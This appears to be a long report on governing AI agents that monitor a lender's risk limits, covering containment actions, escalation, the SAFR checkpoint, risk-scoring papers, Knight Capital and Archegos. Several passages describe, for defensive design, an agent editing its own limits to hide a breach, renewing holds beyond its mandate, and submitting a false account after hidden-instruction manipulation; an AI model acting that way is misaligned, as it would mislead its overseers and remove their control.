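Some of the reasons for the bar depend on how good agents are, and others would apply to a perfect one.

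| Reason | Would it fade as agents improve? | What else could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no authority to accept risk for the owners | No | A change in the law, or a board that decides in more detail beforehand |
| The agent can't answer for its choice | No | A named person with real control over what the agent may do |
| A monitor that can edit its limits can hide a breach | No; a more capable agent might hide it better | Keeping control of the limits elsewhere |
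| Trade-offs between harms are value judgements | Partly; agents may get better at predicting what directors would choose | Directors who write down their priorities |
| Some errors are irreversible | Largely, if the error rate falls and someone can show that it has | Avoiding irreversible responses |

The fourth row is the least certain, because an agent that had studied all the board's past decisions might predict the next one very accurately and save the directors some meetings. But a prediction of what they would choose isn't their consent, and they may want to change their minds, as a lender's board might after a scandal about how it treats poor borrowers.

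In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) offer a way to estimate how such reasons change over time. They work at Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group, but their method isn't the group's official policy. It scores a job from 0 to 1 on four risks of automating it: losing know-how that staff have never written down, becoming less able to cope when systems fail, exposure to rules that require human oversight, and losing public trust. After a basic test of whether automation would save enough money, a score of 0.70 or more on any of the four keeps a person involved. A job that reaches this threshold for know-how or coping with failures stays with people. One that reaches it for regulation goes to AI under human supervision, and one that reaches it for trust stays with a person whom AI assists.

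The method then projects the scores forward, assuming that each year the risk of not coping with failures falls by 0.02 as AI becomes more reliable, while exposure to regulation rises by 0.05. A job that scores 0.75 on the first and 0.62 on the second, and passes everything else, stays with people today. In three years the first score would be 0.69, which passes, but the second would be 0.77, which fails. The AI may then do the work, but a person still has to supervise it.

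The annual changes are assumptions, the weights come from discussions within the lab, and the examples are stylised jobs, so the numbers are weak evidence. The assumption about regulation could also be wrong, since the EU has just postponed its rules. Separating the two trends is still useful, because a company that reviews its bar only when a better model comes out will miss changes in the law.

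Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also propose a warning that appears when software does at least 80% of a process, measured by working time, unless a regulator requires human involvement at some step. Suppose an agent spends 45 hours dealing with a breach and the directors spend five making the decision. The process is 90% automated, and the warning appears because the directors' involvement is required by company policy rather than by a regulator. Limiting the exception to regulation is hard to defend, since a careful decision by directors is worth as much under a policy. But the warning is reasonable, because directors who only see finished options from an agent may gradually lose the ability to judge them, and their authority to decide would then be of little use.

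## What an agent may do before people decide

If the agent finds a breach at two in the morning, such as a late-loan rate of 4.2%, even a board that can decide within a day will not decide for several hours. In the meantime, the company can let the agent use *containment*, a temporary action that stops exposure from growing and leaves the decision about the breach open. For example, the agent could hold applications from new borrowers in a queue until people arrive at work.

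An agent can contain a breach safely if the action meets five conditions:

- The board, or an executive it has authorised, put the action on a list beforehand.
- Staff can reverse it quickly and cheaply.
- It has a maximum size and an expiry time, and the agent can't renew it.
- People hear about it at once.
- It can't alter a limit, a measurement or a status.

The agent may take only the actions on the list. If it comes up with a new way to reduce late loans, it can put the idea in its report. It may not renew a hold, because renewing a one-day hold every night would in effect close the new-borrower business without anyone having decided to. The software that enforces the hold should send the message to staff, because a malfunctioning agent may not report what it did.

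Some actions are only partly reversible. Staff can release a queued application in the morning, but an applicant who needed the money that night may already have gone to a more expensive lender.

The lender gains more from automatic containment when the exposure can grow quickly. Suppose it approves 300 loans to new borrowers on an ordinary night. At their usual late rate of 6.6%, about 20 would end up late. That would raise the company's late rate by roughly 0.02 percentage points, and only after at least a month. The agent could therefore leave the 4.2% for the chief executive to deal with at nine o'clock with almost no effect.

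Fraud is different because losses can grow quickly overnight. If a gang starts taking out a £5,000 loan every two minutes at midnight, it will have £1.35 million by nine. An agent that stops lending after ten suspicious loans limits the loss to £50,000. If a needless overnight pause costs £10,000 in lost profit, the lender comes out ahead even if only one alarm in 130 is real. Those odds justify a short pause in lending, but not accusing a customer of fraud.

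### Stops that the law requires

Exposures grow faster still in financial markets, where regulators require some stops to be automatic. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection.

A broker's systems must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a credit or capital threshold that people set in advance. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the systems must also deal with erroneous and duplicate orders. According to the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), they must block orders in securities that the broker or customer is restricted from trading, and surveillance staff must receive reports of trades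 immediately.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. If a customer could raise its own credit limit, the limit would not restrict its trading. Brokers may use another company's software, but they must investigate how it works and not rely only on the supplier's word, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*.

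In its *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, faults firms that don't document why they changed a threshold, that leave a temporary increase in place, or that let a trading venue set their thresholds unilaterally.

The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, are also binding. An investment firm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends, and its systems must block or cancel orders that break the limits. A separate control must switch off a trading strategy after it has repeated a preset number of times, and the strategy stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

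The firm must also have a *kill functionality*, the ability to cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue immediately in an emergency. It can send an order that its own controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. So software can stop trading by itself, but only a person can override a block or restart a strategy. The lender isn't subject to either set of rules, but it could sensibly copy that arrangement.

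### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The American rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, nearly destroyed itself in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Feldman) recounts that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the firm's servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server once had a feature that stopped it from sending orders to the market when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the feature and never retested the code.

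After the market opened, Knight's server kept sending orders. The SEC found that, while processing 212 small customer orders, the system sent millions of orders and completed more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Exiting these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the error. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC's fine was the first under the market access rule.

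Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 automated emails that named the router and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and the SEC found that nobody acted on them.

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, according to the SEC, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. At the average speed of that morning's trading, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Even a $100 million limit, if connected, would have stopped the system within about 41 seconds.

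Staff tried to find the fault while the orders continued, and at one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This is a strong argument for containing a fault without waiting for a diagnosis. It also suggests that the stop mechanism should be separate from the system it controls, because a safeguard inside that system can fail along with it.

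### A checkpoint before each action

A trading limit checks a few numbers, such as the size of an order. An agent that can hold applications, move money and write to customers needs a broader check. On 3 July 2026, MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, and a group of companies published a white paper that describes one, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Boksic (2026) names HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa among the paper's co-authors in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, a blog post for a company that sells software for monitoring such systems.

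SAFR is not regulatory guidance and doesn't set out what supervisors expect now or later, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out. It therefore has less regulatory force than the MAS guidelines on AI risk issued in October. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. The law firm bases this prediction on earlier voluntary MAS frameworks, which came to shape MAS's supervision.

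SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components, which would handle the lender's overnight hold as follows.

The agent first submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The checkpoint checks the agent's identity against a register, then retrieves the relevant rules from the company's *controls repository*. These rules can include laws, company policies and customers' instructions. For the lender, they would include the board's list of containment actions.

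Next, a *disposition engine* denies the action, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically, or "observes" it, which means letting it go ahead but flagging it for monitoring, as Fintech News Singapore explains. Boksic lists the five factors that affect the choice: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly the action could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is.

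The last factor causes a problem when a tolerance is breached. A lender with three tolerance breaches a year will rarely use its containment powers, so every use will look unusual. If the engine sends every unusual action to a person, the overnight hold will wait until morning. The lender would have to tell the engine that rarity is no reason to delay an action on the board's list.

Finally, an audit log records the envelope, the agent's mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reasons for it, and how long each stage took. It does this whatever the outcome, and nobody can alter an entry later without leaving a trace. The white paper criticises current methods of escalation, such as an email or a dashboard flag, for having no deadline and no audit record, and Knight's 97 emails would be a fair example.

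The white paper acknowledges that an agent manipulated by hidden instructions may submit an envelope containing a false but consistent account of what it did. The lender's checkpoint should therefore read the late-loan rate directly from the database, not from the envelope. Companies can also install SAFR as a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to other software, so that the check doesn't rely on the agent to ask for it.

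Mastercard and Visa helped write the paper and supplied some of its case studies, so those case studies are better evidence that SAFR is workable than that it catches bad actions. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* that MAS has released a free working version, which outsiders can now test. According to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, the next phase includes a common way for banks to check whom an outside agent represents and what it may do.

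### Scoring actions and setting cut-offs

SAFR leaves each company to decide where automatic execution ends and escalation begins. Two research papers propose rules with numbers in them.

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores an action from 0 to 1 on several kinds of risk, such as privacy and reversibility, then takes a weighted average and multiplies it by 100. In its sample scheme, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead automatically, one from 30 to 60 needs extra safeguards, and one above 60 goes to a person. In one example, signing a user up to an untrusted website scores 58, so the agent must first confirm the user's identity and email address.

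*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) uses four risk levels for an agent's actions: low (0), medium (1), high (2) and critical (3). Each action has a set starting level. The level rises by one for each of several factors, including affecting more than 10 records, handling more than five items in a batch, and being irreversible. It falls by one if the action affects only a single record, and by another one if the action stays within the user's own shop. A person must approve any action that ends at high or critical.

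Here is how the two rules might treat three actions at the lender. The AURA scores assume five equally weighted risks (authority, reversibility, money, harm to customers, and privacy). The individual scores and starting levels are invented.

| Action | AURA | Pan and Hou |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 300 applications overnight | 18: goes ahead | Medium, raised to critical: needs approval |
| Sell £10 million of late loans | 80: goes to a person | High, raised to critical: needs approval |
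| Change the ceiling from 4.0% to 4.5% | 24: goes ahead | High, lowered to medium: goes ahead |

Both rules stop the sale. But Pan and Hou's rule also delays the hold, and both rules would let the agent raise the ceiling, the one thing it must never do. Raising the ceiling means editing a single number, which costs nothing, affects no customer directly and is easy to undo. In AURA, this edit scores 1.0 for exceeding the agent's authority and 0.2 for reversibility, but the other three scores are zero, so the average is only 0.24.

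Both papers have ways to avoid this. AURA also measures how concentrated the risk is and lets fixed rules override the score. The change to the ceiling would score about 78 out of 100 for concentration, enough to justify a closer look. Pan and Hou's system checks an agent's permissions before it assesses risk, so it would stop an agent without permission to edit the ceiling before scoring the change. The lender should use permissions to protect its limits and use scores for actions that the agent could reasonably take.

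Neither paper derives its cut-offs from the cost of mistakes. Satta Chiris and Mishra are also inconsistent about a score of 60, since another of their examples blocks an action with that score altogether. The lender could set a cut-off by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake, as it did for loan sales. If a review costs £50 and a mistake £3,000, a review that catches every mistake pays for itself once more than about 1.7% of actions go wrong, so a cut-off of 30 is right only if the error rate passes 1.7% near that score. If a mistake cost £10,000, the break-even rate would fall to 0.5%, and the cut-off should be lower.

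To find these error rates, somebody has to check a sample of the actions that nobody reviewed at the time. Pan and Hou report results from business software with 85 tools for agents. Over four weeks, agents made 1,247 calls that could change data, and 23 of them (1.8%) went to a person needlessly. Pan and Hou also give an average escalation rate of 18.3%. If that covers the same calls, about 228 were escalated and one in ten of those was needless, which is reasonable. But these figures don't measure the more dangerous mistakes, the calls that should have gone to a person and didn't.

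Human review can be expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service AI agent. According to the article, no single formula can show whether a human checkpoint works. It suggests gathering evidence on how often reviewers catch serious problems, change what the agent does, or only add delay.

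Cut-offs can also loosen without anyone choosing to move them. AURA can store past approvals and, once an agent seems reliable enough, switch from human checks to automatic approval. If the chief executive approved ten extensions of the hold in a row, a system built this way might approve the next one automatically. The lender should treat any such change as a new delegation that needs a signature. It would help to record why each action required its level of checking, as Zagarella proposes in a draft internet standard from August 2026.

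### When stopping does harm

An agent that can only stop things can still do damage. Of the 300 applicants in the lender's queue, about 280 would probably keep up with their payments. They are waiting because of what other borrowers did. If the hold turns into a refusal, some of them will pay more elsewhere or go without. New borrowers may also be younger than other customers or more likely to be recent immigrants, so the lender should check that a pause complies with discrimination law before putting it on the list.

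Automatic sales are more dangerous. Suppose an investment fund owns £100 million of bonds, owes £80 million, and has told its agent to keep debt at or below 80% of assets. If the bonds lose 5% of their value, debt rises to 84% of assets, and the agent has to sell £20 million of bonds to get back to 80%. If that sale pushes prices down by another 2%, the agent has to sell £6 million more. Other funds with the same rule will be selling too, and none of them can undo a sale when prices recover.

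In the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reported that a fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price, so it sold faster as the panic grew. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The exchange disputed how much the sale had contributed to the crash. Still, the pause gave buyers time to return, which continued selling would not have done.

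Because a sale also reduces the exposure, it is a possible response to a breach, so the board or its delegate should decide whether to sell. The fund's agent could contain the breach by refusing to buy more bonds.

Even cancelling orders can increase risk. A trading firm might have bought shares and placed orders to sell them. If its kill function cancels all open orders, the firm is left holding the shares. An agent's list of permitted actions should therefore distinguish actions that prevent new exposure from actions that block a reduction in existing exposure.

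### The lender's permissions at 4.2%

The lender can put all this into a table that its board approves and its software enforces.

| Action | Agent's permission | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Recount late loans and save the evidence | Does it alone | Can read payment records but not edit them |
| Alert the chief executive, chief risk officer and head of lending | Does it alone | Immediately, then hourly until someone replies |
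| Hold new borrowers' applications in a queue | Does it alone | Up to 24 hours, once per breach; the duty manager can end it at any time |
| Postpone advertising to new borrowers | Does it alone | Same time limit |
| Extend the hold | Proposes | Chief executive decides |
| Correct a suspected data error | Proposes | Risk function confirms |
| Tighten lending rules or sell late loans | Proposes | Board or its delegate decides |
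| Allow a rate above 4.0% for a time | Supplies forecasts | Board or its delegate decides |
| Change the ceiling or the definition of "late" | No access | Board decides, on evidence from the risk function |
| Override the calculated status or close the breach | No access | Board or its delegate closes it after a check by the risk function |
| Edit the log, this table or its own permissions | No access | Two people approve any change to the table or permissions; nobody edits the log |
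| Anything else | Proposes | Software blocks it by default |

Computer security tools already work in a similar way. rfxn's documentation, *Action tiers*, describes one that makes certain reversible blocks by itself, notifies the operator and allows 15 minutes for a veto. Reversible actions with a bigger impact need the operator's approval first. Destructive actions, such as deleting part of a file, need separate approval each time. The tool refuses any command it doesn't recognise unless the operator explicitly overrides the refusal.

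The lender still has to decide what happens if nobody answers within the 24 hours. Under the European trading rules, a strategy that has switched itself off stays off until a person restarts it. That rule suits a risk that can grow by millions in a minute, and it would suit the lender if the agent had stopped lending because of suspected fraud. For the late-loan rate, letting the hold expire is better because another night's lending adds only about 0.02 points. The breach stays open, and the agent keeps sending alerts, now also to the chair of the risk committee.

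## How well escalation to people works

Once the agent's 24 hours are up, people become responsible for handling the breach. This is safer only if the right people hear about the breach in time and respond usefully, though companies tend to assume that it is.

### Waiting for the board

If the lender's board meets every quarter and breaches happen at random times, the next meeting is on average about 46 days after a breach, half of the 91 days between meetings. If a breach happens the day after a meeting, the next one is nearly three months away.

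The real wait is usually longer. Many boards close their papers about two weeks before a meeting, so a breach in those two weeks isn't reported until the following meeting, and the average wait rises to 60 days. Uneven gaps between meetings also lengthen the wait. A board with gaps of 60, 60, 60 and 185 days still meets four times a year, but its average wait is 62 days even without a paper deadline, because more breaches fall in the long gap.

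Suppose the lender's late-loan rate is 4.2% and rising by 0.2 points a month. After 60 days it will be about 4.6%. If the response then takes another five months to work, the rate could reach 5.6% before it stops rising, close to the lender's capacity of 6.0%.

The lender can shorten the wait by letting someone decide between board meetings. A risk committee that meets monthly and has the authority to decide cuts the average wait to about 15 days. The lender could also require the chair to hold a special meeting within seven days of any tolerance breach, or let the committee's chair and the chief executive decide together, which could take a day or two. Directors have less time to read before a special meeting, and some won't be able to attend. But a lender with three tolerance breaches a year would need only three such meetings, provided nobody calls one for every early warning.

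A response deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence. The lender could give the chief risk officer four hours to acknowledge an alert, and have the software send it to the chair of the risk committee if the officer doesn't. If the committee hasn't decided within a week, the matter could go to a special meeting of the full board, with the containment measures still in force.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

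In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one client defaulted: Archegos Capital Management, which managed the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. The bank's board appointed four directors to investigate, and they hired the law firm Paul, Weiss, which interviewed more than 80 people. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes in unusual detail who knew of the breaches and what they did.

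Archegos bet on shares mainly through *swaps*, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gains on the shares and Archegos paid the bank any losses. It put up collateral, called *margin*, in case it couldn't pay. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the standard margin on these swaps from an average of 20% of their value to 7.5%.

The bank had two main limits on what it could lose if Archegos defaulted. *Potential exposure*, the largest estimated loss outside the worst 5% of outcomes, had a limit of $20 million. *Scenario exposure*, the estimated loss in a market crash after deducting margin, had a limit of $250 million.

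| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | Potential exposure reaches $203 million, ten times its limit |
| 22 July 2020 | Scenario exposure reaches $828 million, more than three times its limit |
| 24 August 2020 | Potential exposure reaches $528 million, 26 times its limit |
| September 2020 | The bank switches to a milder crash scenario, and the exposure is still nearly twice the limit; a committee of senior executives discusses Archegos |
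| December 2020 | Archegos appears on page 47 of an appendix to the board's papers |
| Early 2021 | The bank raises the two limits to $50 million and $500 million while downgrading Archegos's credit rating |
| 8 March 2021 | The committee discusses Archegos again |
| 24 March 2021 | Archegos tells the bank that it can't meet the next day's demand for margin |
| 26 March 2021 | The bank declares a default and starts selling the shares |

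The bank recorded the potential exposure as a breach for 169 days. Scenario exposure was over its limit almost every week from mid-July 2020 until the default, about eight months later.

The analyst who covered Archegos noticed the problem early and kept pressing for more margin. In September 2020 he told his supervisor that he no longer trusted the trading business's own risk team, which was "run by a salesperson learning the role". The supervisor agreed, but they went back to that same team, which told them it was making progress.

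The two heads of the business received weekly reports on Archegos for more than a year. Both later said they had not been familiar with it, and neither thought he was responsible for its American swaps.

The committee that discussed Archegos in September included the investment bank's chief risk officer, its chief operating officer and the head of equities. The bank had created the committee that year, after losing $214 million on another fund. The committee asked the credit team to report any changes and to bring Archegos back at "a future meeting". That meeting took place more than five months later. By then, Archegos had about $20 billion of swaps with the bank, four times as much as the next-largest client.

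At the second meeting, the committee gave the business about a week to make progress in moving Archegos to a stricter margin system. If that failed, the business was to ask Archegos for $250 million. Two weeks earlier, the bank had sent Archegos a proposal that required about $1.3 billion, and none of the committee's members could later recall where the $250 million figure came from. The bank never collected the $250 million, and from 11 to 19 March it paid out $2.4 billion of spare margin at Archegos's request.

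The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos on the evening of 24 March. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had escalated the breaches to the board. The December appendix listed Archegos among many other clients, and the minutes record no discussion of it.

The bank's escalation rules partly explain this. The committee was supposed to refer a case upwards only when its members disagreed. They agreed about Archegos, so it went no further. Under another rule, scenario breaches above $125 million went to the investment bank's chief risk officer, and those above $1 billion went to the global chief credit officer. At $828 million, Archegos was over three times its limit but below the $1 billion threshold. It would have gone higher if the thresholds had also been based on how long a breach had lasted or how many times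 over its limit a client was.

There may have been another way for the risk to reach senior leaders. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* points out that American rules for swap dealers required the unit's board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on risk exposure. The investigators did not discuss that duty.

Warnings can also lose their urgency as they pass through a long chain of people. If each of five people has a 90% chance of passing a warning on with its urgency intact, it reaches the end intact only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Automatically sending a copy to the chair of the board's risk committee avoids the chain. The copy also needs current figures. Credit Suisse's risk committees worked from data that were four to six weeks old, and in September 2020 one executive approved a limit excess from June.

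Nobody can know how much money an earlier escalation would have saved. Archegos probably misled Credit Suisse about the size of its positions, and Nomura, Morgan Stanley and UBS also lost money on Archegos. But Credit Suisse had the right to demand more margin on three days' notice, and an executive who took the breaches seriously in September would have had about six months to use it. Credit Suisse (2021) acknowledged the findings in a response published with the report.

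A more accurate monitor would have made little difference, since the existing one had already detected the breach. No one at the bank had to make a decision by a fixed date.

### Too many alerts

Archegos was one of many open breaches. In October 2020, Credit Suisse's internal auditors counted 180 breaches from new trades or collateral movements, open for an average of 47 days, and 824 from market movements, open for an average of 100 days. One breach among about a thousand attracts little attention. Senior staff told the investigators that they received more reports than they could digest.

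They also had a reason to ignore potential exposure. The bank had changed how it calculated the figure in January 2020, and some of the large numbers that followed turned out to be errors. Staff got used to investigating the number before acting on the risk, or to discounting it. People who receive mostly false alerts from an AI agent would probably develop the same habit.

A company can reduce the load without hiding anything by combining all the alerts about one client into a single case and sorting the cases by how far over the limit they are and for how long. Archegos, at 26 times its limit, would probably have been near the top of the list. Tolerance breaches also need a separate channel from routine alerts, so that a director who gets a message through it knows a decision is due.

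Better software may not solve the attention problem. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models people who review an AI system's work and predicts that they put in less effort as the system improves. In that model, a very good system with an inattentive reviewer can do worse than a weaker system with an alert reviewer.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People with this bias may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

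How well people catch an AI system's errors can vary with their experience. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

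In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before they saw the AI's advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The paper reports the 38 cases as a bias of about 7% (38 ÷ 560). The rate would be higher among cases with wrong advice, because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make the experts give in more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

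People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. The rate of following bad advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

Such differences may arise from how much people care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine had paid online workers to judge something they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. This is mildly reassuring about directors, who know their company and answer for its results. But the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues were also experts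 doing a familiar task, and incorrect advice greatly misled them.

Lending studies come closer to the lender's problem because they measure money. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,490 loans at a Chinese company where an AI system made a recommendation and one of 24 loan officers then decided. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI. The officers added about 9% on average but reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms, which is doubtful because the officers lent more money for longer.

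The officers added more value when they recorded information the AI didn't have, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. They did worse during peak hours, around national holidays, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. By analogy, directors are most likely to improve on an agent's plan when they know something that isn't in its data, and least likely to do so when the breach is the last item on a long agenda.

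Other studies disagree about whether people add anything. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which automated decisions earned 10.2% more profit than human ones, with 6.8% fewer defaults. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) reports that at a company that makes very small loans, the default rate was 10.6% when people evaluated applications and 5.2% when AI did so alone with the same data. *Second Opinions* found evidence that people do add information, using data from LendingClub, an online lender that selects some borrowers at random for human checks. The staff's changes to interest rates helped predict who would default, even after allowing for the AI's prediction.

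The value of human review depends on whether reviewers reject the right plans. Suppose an agent recommends good plans for 90 out of 100 breaches, and directors reject five of the 10 bad ones. If they also reject more than five of the good plans, their review does more harm than good, assuming that rejecting a good plan is as harmful as approving a bad one.

Tian Lu found the same pattern in a field experiment with loan officers. He told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that most of the benefit of disagreeing with the algorithm came from a few cases where its reasons seemed to contradict one another, and that frequent disagreement made decisions worse. When officers could see its reasons, they disagreed about as often as before but chose their cases better.

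None of the people in these studies were directors or were deciding whether a company should operate above its ceiling. The studies are good evidence that a person's approval doesn't guarantee a better decision, but they are weak evidence of how often a board would make the wrong one.

### Whether people say what they know

Escalation also depends on people being willing to deliver bad news. *Psychological safety* means people can admit doubts or raise concerns without expecting to suffer for it. In a January 2026 survey by COSO and the accounting firm Crowe, only 20% of respondents reported high psychological safety in leadership discussions. Luttenton and colleagues, who used the survey in their COSO paper, describe it as global and covering risk leaders and practitioners, but give no sample size.

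The figure therefore can't support a precise claim about companies in general. Some of the other 80% may also have chosen a middle answer rather than saying they felt unsafe. But the respondents would normally write the escalations, so their reluctance matters more than most people's. Luttenton and colleagues think this reluctance limits what any risk programme can achieve, because leaders who don't feel safe soften bad news or wait for certainty.

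A separate survey of 331 executives by the American accountants' institute and North Carolina State University found that 74% had faced a significant operational surprise in the previous five years, The Accountant reports. Some of those surprises were probably unforeseeable, so the survey doesn't show how often someone knew about a risk and kept quiet.

An AI agent can help here because it has no bonus or promotion to protect. It can send the 4.2% figure to the chair of the risk committee and the chief executive at the same time, so no employee has to find the courage to report it. This benefit disappears if a manager has to approve the message first. The agent also can't report what nobody has entered in a database, such as the analyst's doubts about his colleagues at Credit Suisse, so staff still need a way to tell a director such things directly.

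### What to put in front of the board

Luttenton and colleagues complain that risk teams send boards everything they have, which buries the important points. They want updates to cover what has changed, what matters most, what management is doing, and what the board needs to decide. They also want each topic to have a named owner and a trigger for further escalation.

An escalation about a breach also has to show the directors the reading next to the ceiling, how uncertain the reading is, and a forecast for each option. The lender's escalation on the afternoon of 1 June might look like this.

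| Item | What the directors read |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Choose option A, B or C, and set the highest late-loan rate the company may run in the meantime |
| Deadline | 8 June. If the risk committee has not decided by then, the full board meets on 10 June |
| Reading | 4.2% (4,200 of 100,000 loans), against a ceiling of 4.0% and a capacity of 6.0% |
| What changed | New borrowers have grown from 20% of loans to 40%, which explains the whole rise from 3.4%. Sales staff earn a bonus for each new customer |
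| Already done | The chief executive has paused lending to new borrowers until 15 June |
| Uncertainty | We counted every loan, so there is no sampling error. The forecasts assume that 6.6% of new borrowers pay late. If that rises to 7.6%, option A ends at 4.1%, still above the ceiling |
| Option A | Stop lending to new borrowers until they make up 30% of loans. The rate may rise to 4.3% at first, then should fall to 3.8% by late November. Costs £3 million in profit, with a 1% chance of reaching 6.0% |
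| Option B | Keep lending and allow up to 4.5% for six months. No immediate cost, with a 6% chance of reaching 6.0% |
| Option C | Sell 209 late loans. The rate falls just below 4.0% at once, but new borrowers still make up 40% of loans |
| Owner and next trigger | Head of lending. The directors hear again at once if the rate passes 4.5% |
| Recommendation | On a separate page |

The request and the deadline come first so that a director who reads only two lines will see them. The row on uncertainty shows the directors which assumption to question. A rise of one percentage point in new borrowers' late rate would make option A fail, so they might ask how the most recent loans are doing.

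The risk function should check the agent's draft before the directors rely on it, but that check shouldn't delay the first alert. The chair can have the figure alone immediately and the full page that afternoon.

### When to show the recommendation

The separate page recommends option A, allowing a rate of up to 4.5% until 30 November and ending the sales bonus. Directors who see it first may spend the meeting looking for reasons to agree, but if they never see it, they lose what may be the best analysis available.

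A reasonable compromise is to have each director read the facts and options, then write down a choice and one reason for it before reading the recommendation. Writing first also stops the other directors from simply adopting the most senior director's opinion. It takes perhaps ten minutes, which is little time for a decision the board makes three times a year.

The evidence for this order is suggestive. The pathologists who committed to an answer first seldom changed their minds, while Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists often went along with bad advice. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and the pathologists still made more harmful changes than helpful ones. People who have written down an answer may also defend it too stubbornly, which is a problem if the agent is usually right.

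The recommendation should include its reasons, given what Lu found about loan officers. For option A, the lender's page could state that the plan is worth its £3 million cost only if losses to staff, suppliers and funders count as well as losses to shareholders. A director who would count only shareholders' losses can then see where they disagree with the recommendation.

If the agent chose the options, it still influences the decision even when its recommendation is hidden. It might have left out a cheaper plan, such as requiring proof of income from new borrowers. Someone in the risk function should add at least one option without looking at the agent's list.

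### Checking that approval is more than a formality

A board that always approves the agent's plan may be inattentive, or the plans may be good. Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the directors catch every mistake. They would still approve ten plans in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and at three breaches a year, ten plans would take more than three years to accumulate. A single board's approval rate is therefore nearly useless as a test of whether its directors are paying attention.

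Rehearsals are more informative. Once or twice a year, the risk function can give the directors an invented breach and a recommendation with a serious flaw, such as a plan that gets below 4.0% only by counting loans as late after 45 days instead of 30. The directors should know that some rehearsals contain a flaw, but not which ones, and nobody should plant a flaw in a real decision. A few rehearsals can't measure how often the board would catch a bad plan, but if every director approves the flawed one, the chair knows there is a problem.

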